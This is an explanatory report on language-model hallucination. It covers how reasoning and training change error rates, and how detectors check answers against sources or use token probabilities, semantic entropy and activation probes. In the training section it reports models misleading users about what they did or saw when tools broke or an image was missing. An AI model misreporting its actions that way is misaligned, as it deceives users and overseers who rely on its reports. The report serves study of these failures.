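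The rise in cause-and-effect errors is more surprising, because predicting how a fire or flood will spread seems to be a step-by-step task that a trace should help with. One possible explanation is that a single misapplied rule makes every later step wrong. Another is that a longer trace may lead models to give more weight to the false information on notice boards in some of these levels. The models were supposed to trust what the character had observed, but Liu and colleagues found that they consistently relied on such written claims instead. The averages don't show which explanation is right, and with only nine cause-and-effect levels, a few hard ones could have a large effect.

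The effect of reasoning also depended on the format of the description. When the description included earlier observations, Sonnet's error rate rose from 16.6% with reasoning off to 20.4% with it on, and Opus's rose from 15.5% to 19.6%. In the two formats without earlier observations, reasoning changed the error rate by at most slightly more than one percentage point. Reasoning therefore seems to do harm mainly when the model has to keep track of earlier observations.

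Comparing different models would have been misleading. The strongest reasoning models tend to be newer and better in other ways too, and such a comparison can't separate those improvements from the effect of the trace. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, made errors on 12.6% of the grid questions, compared with 5.0% to 8.1% for GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's older reasoning models. But Opus 4.6 with reasoning off did better than every reasoning model in the test except GPT-5.5, and it did slightly worse with reasoning on.

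### Error rates from OpenAI

Most figures from developers have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, compares a fast model, gpt-5-main, with a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. Because these are separate models, the difference between them may come from their training as well as from reasoning. Both models, and several others, answered SimpleQA questions without web search. The last two columns below are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

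| Model | Reasons first? | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| gpt-5-main | No | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% |
| o3 | Yes | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | No | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Yes | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

The larger reasoning models were about ten points more accurate than the fast models of the same generation, a bigger difference than in Qwen3-8B. This may be because the larger models store more obscure facts that a reasoning trace can help retrieve, but their training could also explain the difference.

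In Kalai and colleagues' comparison of two small models, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained often and gave far fewer wrong answers than the other model. But when it did answer, it was still wrong more than half the time.

Most people use ChatGPT with web search available. A chart in the same OpenAI system card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives error rates for this setup on prompts typical of real conversations.

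| Model | Reasons first? | Claims that are wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | No | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | Yes | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

In the GPT-5 generation, the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, made about half as many false claims as the fast model, and its responses contained more correct claims. In the previous generation, however, o3 was hardly better than GPT-4o on individual claims, and slightly more of its responses contained a major error. Since o3 also wrote a reasoning trace, the trace alone was not enough to make gpt-5-thinking more accurate.

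These error rates are lower than those on SimpleQA, but the questions also differ, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of web search. A language model with web access graded the answers, and people who checked its verdicts on individual claims agreed with 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Grading mistakes could affect the exact error rates of gpt-5-thinking and o3, but they are less likely to explain such a large difference between the two.

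OpenAI's more recent reports cover reasoning effort in more detail. The GPT-5.6 card from July 2026 plots results across effort levels because, OpenAI explains, a single score gives a less complete picture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a hallucination test based on real conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The test measures how often a new model's reply contains any error and how often it repeats the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings.

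This suggests that Astra depends less on a long trace to get facts right than its predecessor did. The comparison is between two models at the same setting, so it doesn't measure how much users would gain by raising Astra's effort. OpenAI points out that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the conversations are ones in which earlier models failed.

The low settings matter because most people use them. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs all its safety tests, such as those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting available in its products, to cover the vast majority of use. It measures capabilities at maximum effort, to find the upper limit of what a model can do. A customer who sees a high capability score and then uses the model at its lowest setting may get noticeably worse answers, at least on tasks where reasoning helps.

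A model can also become more accurate without an increase in effort. In OpenAI's own tests, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT gave about 68% fewer responses with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant (van Weelie, *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, 2026). Some of the improvement may come from length, because OpenAI had also tuned the new version to give shorter answers, which contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

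### The effect of training

The reinforcement learning that trains a model to reason can also change how it responds when it lacks the answer, whether or not a reasoning trace helps with the question.

Several results from 2025 suggested that reasoning makes models hallucinate more. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about public figures, o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions, against 16% for o1, an earlier reasoning model. It also got more right, 59% against 47%, because it declined to answer much less often. Both models produce a reasoning trace, so the presence of one can't explain the difference. According to Wang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models hallucinated substantially more in long factual answers.

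*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested whether models decline questions that can't be answered properly, such as those that lack essential information or rest on a false assumption. Training in reasoning made models 24% worse at this on average. Mathematics problems in a training set normally have answers, so a model isn't penalized for always giving one. If a user leaves out a number that the calculation needs, the same habit leads the model to invent it.

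Some language models can call tools, which are outside programs such as a search engine or a calculator. In experiments reported in *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics, with no tools involved, made a model more likely to hallucinate by calling tools that did not exist. Merely switching a model from direct answers to step-by-step reasoning also increased this kind of hallucination, so training isn't the only cause.

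But the GPT-5 results suggest that different training can undo much of this harm. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks it could not complete, including some with broken tools or missing information, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The table compares it with o3 on four tests. The first three measure how often the model's responses misled the user about what it had done or seen, and the fourth measures how often it correctly declined to answer unanswerable questions.

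| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle: misleading responses | 47% | 17% |
| Web search tool broken: misleading responses | 61% | 11% |
| Question about a missing image: misleading responses | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench: correct abstentions | 44% | 53% |

The improvement was largest on tests that closely resemble the new training, such as questions about an image the user never supplied. On AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of questions, gpt-5-thinking still failed to abstain nearly half the time. It may have learned to recognize particular kinds of impossible task better than the limits of its knowledge in general.

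This progress has continued, according to OpenAI's figures. When the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did, with both models at maximum effort. The 2025 failures are therefore poor evidence that a current reasoning model will hallucinate more than a fast one. They fit Gao and colleagues' finding that rewarding only right answers encourages guessing.

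In experiments that kept the model's weights the same, switching reasoning on had mixed effects on accuracy, depending on the task. In the table below, abstentions count as wrong for the mathematics and factual questions.

| Kind of task | Model | Wrong answers, reasoning off → on | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 61.0% → 20.8% | Helped greatly |
| Reading details from a description | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% → 1.1% | Helped |
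| Trivia (TriviaQA) | Qwen3-8B | 47.8% → 43.6% | Helped a little, but spoiled many right answers |
| Linking two or more facts (HotpotQA) | Qwen3-8B | 66.9% → 64.2% | Helped a little |
| Search-engine questions (NQ-Open) | Qwen3-8B | 61.4% → 60.1% | Almost none |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | Qwen3-8B | 95.8% → 95.0% | Almost none |
| Combining information from several places | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% → 7.5% | Almost none |
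| Recognizing when there is too little evidence | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1% → 1.1% | None |
| Tracking objects over several observations | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0% → 6.2% | Harmed slightly; no change in Opus 4.6 |
| Predicting the result of an action or event | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% → 24.0% | Harmed |

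## How does a detector check an answer against a source?

Many errors remain even after a model reasons. When an answer has to follow a document, a detector can look for errors by comparing the two. The document may come from the user, from a tool such as a database, or from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds in the prompt.

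### From answer to verdict

According to *DecMetrics* (2025), a detector usually splits the answer into claims that each state one fact, checks each claim against the source, and combines the verdicts. Before checking a claim, the detector has to find the relevant part of the source.

AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the documentation for a commercial detector, uses a list of bank charges as an example source. In it, a checking account costs $10 a month, international transfers carry a 1% charge, domestic transfers are free, and late credit card payments carry a 23.99% charge. Suppose a chatbot with this list in its prompt answers, "A checking account costs $10 a month. International transfers carry a 2% charge, and withdrawing cash abroad is free."

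| Claim | Relevant line in the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A checking account costs $10 a month | The monthly fee is $10 | Supported |
| International transfers carry a 2% charge | The charge is 1% | Contradicted |
| Withdrawing cash abroad is free | None | Not mentioned |

The simplest score is the share of claims that the source supports, here one in three. A strict detector flags the whole answer if any claim lacks support, and a lenient one flags it only if the source contradicts a claim. Both would flag this answer because the source contradicts the transfer charge. If the chatbot had given the right charge, only the strict detector would flag the answer, because the source doesn't support the claim about cash.

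A detector has to do more than check whether an answer's words and numbers appear in the source. In one AWS example, an answer gives 23.99% as the transaction charge on a credit card. The source mentions both the card and the number, but 23.99% is the charge for late payment.

A detector sometimes has to combine several sentences from the source to check a claim. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small detectors, gives an example from a broadcast interview. One speaker says airlines will claim that weather and labor problems are out of their control. Another accepts this excuse for weather but not for labor. A summary stating that experts reject both excuses is half wrong, and a detector can find the error only by reading the two remarks together.

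### How splitting affects the result

The score depends on where the detector splits the answer. The bank answer contains three claims in two sentences. A detector that treats each sentence as one claim would find that the source supports one of the two, so the same answer would score 0.5 instead of 0.33.

Splitting can also change what a claim means. A claim such as "It was released in 1997" can't be checked on its own, so the splitter has to replace "it" with a name, and each edit may introduce an error. *TriQua* (2026) compared several splitting methods and found that the one that produced the most self-contained claims was less faithful to the original text.

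These errors seem to be rare with a good splitter. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer it came from, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

The splitter is itself a language model, so it can also replace what the answer states with what it learned in training. If an answer dates the Battle of Hastings to 1065 and the splitter writes 1066, the detector will approve a claim that the answer never made. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found that this happened in 0.2% to 0.5% of claims when the instructions did not permit corrections. The splitter corrected the year in 2% to 3% of claims that contained one. The researchers did not measure how often such corrections hide a hallucination.

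Splitting sentences into single facts also multiplies the number of checks. According to *MiniCheck*, a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts, so comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. In its tests, GPT-4 was about as accurate when it judged whole sentences instead, and cost half as much. *MiniCheck* concludes that splitting isn't worth the expense when a detector already has the right document. Splitting may still help a detector search for evidence, and it shows the user which part of a sentence is wrong.

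### Three kinds of judge

An entailment classifier is a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It reads a document and a claim and returns a score, usually from 0 to 1. *MiniCheck* counts a claim c as supported if

max over j of M(Dⱼ, c) > 0.5

where M is the classifier's score and D₁, D₂ and so on are the documents. One supporting document is enough. But if half the evidence is in one document and half in another, the claim fails unless the software joins the two. The classifier also merges "contradicted" and "not mentioned" into one verdict, "unsupported".

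To train the classifier to combine evidence, the researchers had GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact in a claim, so that the fact followed only from both together. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, and other versions that each left out one sentence and so no longer supported the claim. The best version of the classifier, which has 770 million parameters, checked a test set of 13,000 claims for $0.24 of computing time, compared with $107 for GPT-4. At the stated price of $0.80 an hour for a graphics processor (GPU), that is about 12 claims a second. The classifier's output doesn't explain the verdict or show which words are wrong.

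A token-level tagger marks the unsupported words directly, so it needs no splitting. The tagger in *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) reads the source, the question and the whole answer together, and returns a probability of hallucination for each token of the answer. It joins neighboring tokens that score above 0.5 into a single marked phrase. Its training data, RAGTruth, contains 18,000 answers in which people marked the hallucinations. In one, they marked only the words "highest 75%", because the source describes the third quartile as separating the lowest 75% of the data from the rest. The tagger's two versions have 150 million and 396 million parameters, and process 30 to 60 answers a second on one GPU. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends the method to Danish and Icelandic, using a language model to write the hallucinated training answers.

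The third kind of judge is a large language model, either given written instructions alone or fine-tuned for the task. In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Lynx reads a document, a question and an answer, then writes its reasoning as bullet points, followed by PASS or FAIL. Its 2,400 training examples came from four datasets, and the researchers altered half of the answers to make them unfaithful. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning that Lynx learned to imitate.

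One example in the test set shows why someone might pay for a large model. In a football report, Kansas City kicks a 42-yard field goal and the Rams kick a 41-yard one. Asked which team kicked the longest field goal, a model answers "Rams". No sentence in the report directly contradicts this, so the judge has to find and compare the two distances.

Patronus AI, which built Lynx, says in a notice that it has retired the product, so Lynx is now mainly of interest as a design. The paper is still public. Patronus AI gives the smaller version an input limit of 8,000 tokens.

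Large judges are slower and more expensive. *Token-Level Truth*, a December 2025 post from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, estimates that GPT-4 takes 2 to 5 seconds and costs 1 to 3 cents to check an answer. It estimates that a judge running on the developer's own hardware takes 0.5 to 2 seconds. The post promotes a faster alternative, so these estimates may be too high.

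| Judge | Input | Output | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier (*MiniCheck*) | One document, one claim | Score from 0 to 1 | About 12 claims a second | About 2 cents per 1,000 claims |
| Token-level tagger (LettuceDetect) | Source, question, answer | Probability for each token | 30 to 60 answers a second | Time on one GPU |
| Language model with instructions (GPT-4) | Source, question, answer, instructions | Verdict, with reasons if requested | 2 to 5 seconds per answer | $10 to $30 per 1,000 answers |
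| Fine-tuned language model (Lynx) | Source, question, answer | Reasons, then PASS or FAIL | 0.5 to 2 seconds per answer, if typical of local judges | GPU time |

### HaluGate: a tagger with a filter on each side

HaluGate combines a tagger with an entailment classifier. It is part of the vLLM Semantic Router, software that sends each user request to a suitable language model. HaluGate's three small models can run on an ordinary processor.

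| Model | What it reads | What it decides | Default threshold | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | The question | Whether the answer needs checking | 0.6 | 12 ms |
| Detector | Source, question and answer | Which tokens lack support | 0.8 | 45 ms |
| Explainer (optional) | Source and one marked phrase | Whether the source supports, contradicts or doesn't mention the phrase | 0.9 | 18 ms |

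In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The model calls a tool, which returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 meters, but answers that the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 meters tall. Sentinel classifies the question as factual. Detector compares the answer with the tool's output and flags "1950" and "500 meters". Explainer classifies both phrases as contradicting the source and gives them the highest severity, 4. A phrase that the source doesn't mention would get a 2. If Explainer classifies a phrase as supported by the source, HaluGate drops the flag.

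Explainer can therefore remove false alarms but can't find a hallucination that Detector missed. Detector also uses a higher threshold for marking a token (0.8) than LettuceDetect (0.5), whose design it follows. vLLM first tried a single tagger that would also label the type of error, but it performed poorly.

Sentinel keeps HaluGate from checking poems and computer code, where "unsupported" means little. vLLM estimates that about 35% of requests need no check and that skipping them makes the system 72.2% more efficient. These figures are hard to reconcile, since skipping 35% of requests would save about 35% of the checking time if all requests took equally long to check.

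A full check adds 76 milliseconds at the median and 162 in the slowest cases, according to vLLM. That is short compared with the seconds a model needs to write an answer. Long documents take longer to check, and the detector alone needs about 125 milliseconds for a source of 4,000 tokens and 365 for one of 16,000.

HaluGate is off by default, according to vLLM Semantic Router's *Hallucination Detection*. A developer who turns it on chooses whether a flag adds a warning to the response's technical headers, adds one to the text, blocks the answer, or only records the event. Users see a warning in the headers only if the developer's application displays it. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) places the check before the step that stores an answer for reuse.

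If no tool has supplied a source for a factual question, HaluGate can only label the answer "unverified". For example, if a model says Einstein was born in 1900, HaluGate can't tell whether that is correct.

### Searching the web for evidence

Some detectors find their own sources by turning each claim into a search query, downloading the results and passing them to a judge. Jina AI sells a service like this, which takes a statement and returns a score, a true-or-false verdict, a reason and references. Jina AI says each statement costs about $0.006 to check at $0.02 per million tokens, which works out to about 300,000 tokens, the length of several novels.

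A detector's verdict depends on the search that finds its sources. Under *MiniCheck*'s rule, a claim is supported only if some document supports it, so a true claim fails when the search misses the right page. The user then sees the same "unsupported" verdict that an invented claim would get. A detector that separates "contradicted" from "not mentioned" handles missed pages better, because "not mentioned" may just mean that the search failed.

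Old pages can lead a detector to accept false claims or reject true ones. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that outdated evidence could significantly affect results for time-sensitive claims. Jina AI's demonstration includes such a claim, that a certain model is the company's latest, which the service gave a score of 0.95. The claim becomes false as soon as the company releases another model, but the pages that support it stay online.

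Partial evidence can also mislead the judge. Among the claims its system misjudged, *Distill and Align* repeatedly found statements with several parts that the splitter had left whole. The judge found evidence for one part and approved the whole statement. Splitting may be optional when the source is already at hand, but it matters more when each part needs its own search.

### What the large cloud providers offer

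Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell source checking to developers who build on their cloud services.

| | AWS (Amazon) | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Scores for grounding and relevance | Support score, with citations for each sentence | Grounded or ungrounded, with optional explanations |
| Longest source | 100,000 characters | 200 passages of 10,000 characters | 55,000 characters |
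| Longest answer | 5,000 characters | 4,096 words and periods | 7,500 characters |
| Labeled a preview? | No | No | Yes |

AWS's grounding score measures whether the answer follows the source, and its relevance score measures whether the answer addresses the question. The filter blocks answers that score below a threshold, which developers can set from 0 to 0.99. The default version, Classic, lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* recommends the newer Standard version to customers whose filter blocks too many valid answers, but Standard's grounding check is available in only 11 regions. AWS also warns that when an application displays an answer as the model writes it, the user may read an entire irrelevant answer before the check marks it.

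AWS has a separate product for rules that a customer can state precisely, such as who qualifies for a refund. The product uses formal logic to check an answer against the customer's written policy, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). AWS notes that the results depend on how well the customer has defined that policy.

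Google's service treats each sentence as one claim and rejects a sentence that is only partly true. In Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", about *Titanic*, gets no citation, although Winslet was in the film. An answer that combines this sentence with a correct one about the director scores 0.54. The service skips phrases such as "Here is what I found" and responds in under half a second. The default threshold for citing a passage is 0.6. A cited passage may not support the claim. In one of Google's examples, the citation for the film's release in 1997 leads to a passage that doesn't give the year.

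Microsoft's service uses what the company calls a custom language model. According to Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the service supports only English and has a fast mode for live use and a slower one that explains its verdicts. The size limits in the table come from Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, which labels the service a preview. A version built into Azure's content filter works only in four regions and only when the model streams its answer.

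In June 2026, Microsoft's guardrail documentation still labeled the check a preview and listed it as available for models but not for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. If a developer applies to an agent a set of safeguards that includes the check, the check doesn't run.

### Why an answer faithful to a wrong source passes

All these detectors measure agreement with the source, so they miss errors in the source itself. If the bank's list gave an outdated monthly fee, an answer that copied it would pass. Ravi and colleagues write that Lynx counts a wrong answer as faithful if it is consistent with the document, even when the document has nothing to do with the question. AWS's relevance score catches some answers that miss the question, but it doesn't test whether the source is true.

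The risk grows when the software also rewrites answers. Microsoft offers an automatic correction feature in preview. In one of its examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the chatbot answers 5%. The source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024", so the feature changes the answer to 4.5%. If the rate had since risen to 5%, the correction would have replaced a true answer with a false one. Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date, which the detector can't do.

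## How does a detector work when there is no source to check?

When there is no source to check an answer against, some detectors look at how the model produced it. They use the probabilities the model computed for its words, the differences between its answers when it is asked the same question several times, or its internal activations. These methods rely on signs that tend to accompany false answers, so they miss false answers that don't show those signs.

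### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The simplest score is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. The detector flags the answer if the score is low, and it needs no extra model calls to compute it. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), this is the only confidence signal that a model produces automatically when it generates text. Researchers have to ask the model for any other signal or infer it from the text.

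The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer scores 0.81 and a 20-token sentence scores 0.12, though each token was just as likely. Researchers therefore often use p^(1/T), where p is the product and T is the number of tokens, which gives 0.9 for both answers. Perplexity, another common score, is one divided by this number. But averaging can hide a low probability on the one word that matters. If 19 tokens of a sentence each have a probability of 0.99 and the token that gives the year has 0.2, the sentence scores 0.91, higher than the sentence in which every token had 0.9. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues write in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that this correction for length has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification.

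An answer can also get a low probability because there are several ways to word it. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40, "It's Paris" 0.30 and "France's capital is Paris" 0.25. Together, the correct answers have a probability of 95%, but a detector that flags anything below 0.5 would flag all three. Token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each step, has the same weakness. It is close to zero when one token gets nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely, even if they only begin different phrasings of the same answer.

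Users can also ask the model how sure it is, but small models answer this badly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A developer can't correct for this by flagging every answer below a high threshold, say 97%, because no threshold can separate right and wrong answers that get the same number.

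A model's activations may be a better guide to whether its answer is accurate than its stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in the activations that tracks accuracy and another that tracks stated confidence. The two were almost perpendicular, so a change along one hardly affects the other.

Stated confidence can be even worse outside English. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice exam questions in African languages and in English. In the African languages, calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its share of right answers, was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities. In English, the two were about equal. Token probabilities also ranked the answers better in both the African languages and English. Ranking matters more for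 a detector because a developer can correct a steady bias by moving the threshold.

Other comparisons have favored stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the better signal can change with how researchers measure it, even when the answers are identical, so neither can be called better in general. A hybrid method called P(True) shows the model several of its own answers, asks whether a particular one is true, and uses the probability the model assigns to "true" as the score.

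### Comparing repeated answers

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to separate doubt about the fact from variety in the wording. They published it in *Nature* in 2024. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. A second language model sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" therefore count as one meaning.
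3. The software computes how widely the answers are spread over the meanings.

The formula for the last step is

SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) × ln P(Cᵢ)

where P(Cᵢ) is the probability of meaning i and ln is the natural logarithm. The standard version adds up the token-based probabilities of all the sampled answers with that meaning, then rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. A simpler version, which the researchers call discrete, just uses the share of the ten answers with that meaning. It needs only the text and performed about as well.

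Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had answered the question about Kalai's birthday ten times, with these invented counts:

| Meaning | Answers | Share, P | −P × ln P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| 15 June | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 1 January | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.03 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.03 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten different dates would give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. If all ten answers were 3 July, the entropy would be 0 and the detector would not flag the date, even though it is wrong.

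Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy is meant to detect only what they call confabulations, false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. Semantic entropy can't help when a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time.

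Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across six open models from 2023 and five sets of questions, with no source text given to the models. Entropy computed over exact wordings reached 0.69, and P(True) reached 0.70. Grouping answers by meaning therefore improved detection considerably, but at 0.79 the detector still rates the correct answer as more likely to be wrong in about one in five pairs of a correct and a wrong answer.

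Some errors come from the sorting step. In one example, a model answered that a British satellite broadcaster launched its digital service "in 1998" and, in other samples, "on 1 October 1998". The software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. Whether a year and a full date mean the same thing depends on what the user wanted to know.

Longer texts need more preparation because two versions can differ in ways that don't reflect uncertainty. For example, a model may begin a biography with the person's family in one version and their career in the other. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used software to split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the detector computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This worked better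 than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true.

Generating the extra answers takes the most computation. Ten short answers need few tokens, but with reasoning on, Qwen3-8B would use nearly 11,000 tokens to attempt a trivia question ten more times. The software also sorts the answers by meaning, comparing each new answer with one example of every meaning found so far, in both directions. That takes 18 checks when all ten answers agree and up to 90 when they all differ.

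### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy misses more errors when more of them are consistent. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question once in the standard way and 15 more times with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same false meaning. They then tested detectors on two sets of answers. Both sets had the same right answers and the same number of errors, but one had only self-consistent errors and the other had none. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA.

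| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model itself | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, often worse than guessing. This happens because the detector treats higher entropy as higher risk. A self-consistent error has zero or near-zero entropy, while some right answers vary a little, so the detector often ranks the right answer as riskier.

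Tan and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, or slightly more. If the pattern holds for current models, repeated sampling can't find a growing share of the remaining errors.

But different models seldom make the same error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave the same false answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That is probably why adding a probe on a second model helped. The second model is given the first one's answer, and its activations may show that the answer conflicts with what it learned.

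### Reading a model's activations

A probe avoids the cost of repeated answers because it uses numbers the model has already computed. As the model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe turns the list from one layer into a score:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list for token i, and w contains one weight for each number in it. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant, b. The function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training uses tokens already labeled "hallucinated" or "supported" and adjusts only w and b, not the language model.

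Getting the labels is the hard part. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) focuses on entities such as names, dates and citations because it is clear where they start and end. The researchers wrote more than 20,000 prompts that call for detailed answers about subjects such as medicine, law and history, and had open models answer some of them. Claude 4 Sonnet then identified the entities in each answer, searched the web for each one and labeled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinations.

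These labels contain a fair number of mistakes. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the procedure found 80.6% of them, but it also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

Training the probe is also difficult because often only part of a labeled phrase is wrong. In "born in 2002", the only error may be the last token, "02". Early in training, every token in a false phrase counted as hallucinated. Later, training shifted to the highest score in each phrase, so the probe had to score at least one token high in a false phrase and every token low in a true one.

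Once trained, the probe can score each token as the model writes it, with almost no extra computation, so the system can flag an invented name before the sentence ends.

Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version, a LoRA probe, which adds small sets of trainable weights to the model's earlier layers. These weights make hallucinations easier to detect from the activations but can change what the model writes, so training may include a penalty for departing from the original output. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B.

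| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On LongFact, with a threshold that flagged 10% of the supported entities, the LoRA probe found 72% of the hallucinated ones, compared with 39% for semantic entropy. The probes had an advantage, since they learned from about 25,000 labeled answers and semantic entropy uses none. Claude also labeled both the training and the test answers to long questions, so a probe gets credit for reproducing Claude's mistakes. But the training data contained no HealthBench answers and no mathematics, and the probes still did well there. (Other researchers have built detectors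 specifically for reasoning traces.)

The case for probes is weaker on short answers. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA, 0.94 to 0.92. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in older and smaller models. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, average token probability detected wrong trivia answers better than a linear probe did, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.67 respectively for Qwen2.5-7B. The study's probes had only 500 questions for training and testing combined and read only the first few tokens of each answer, which may explain why they did so much worse than those of Obeso and colleagues.

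Roy and colleagues see a different use for probes, which can read the model's activations after it has processed the question but before it writes anything, when there are no token probabilities for the answer yet. For Qwen2.5-7B, this early signal had an AUROC of only 0.63. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found corrected no wrong answers in any of their seven models.

Researchers disagree about whether more complex probes detect hallucinations better than linear ones. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes miss complex patterns and uses a small neural network instead. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared a simple linear probe with twelve alternatives on three models of about 7 billion parameters, and none clearly beat it. When they removed a single direction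 from the activations, detection fell to chance. Their result comes from pairs of matched examples, and benchmark design can distort rankings of these methods, a problem *PARALLAX* (2026) examines.

### Using a probe to train the model

A probe takes little enough compute to score answers throughout reinforcement learning, when a model makes far too many claims to check each one by web search. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes this way on Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks.

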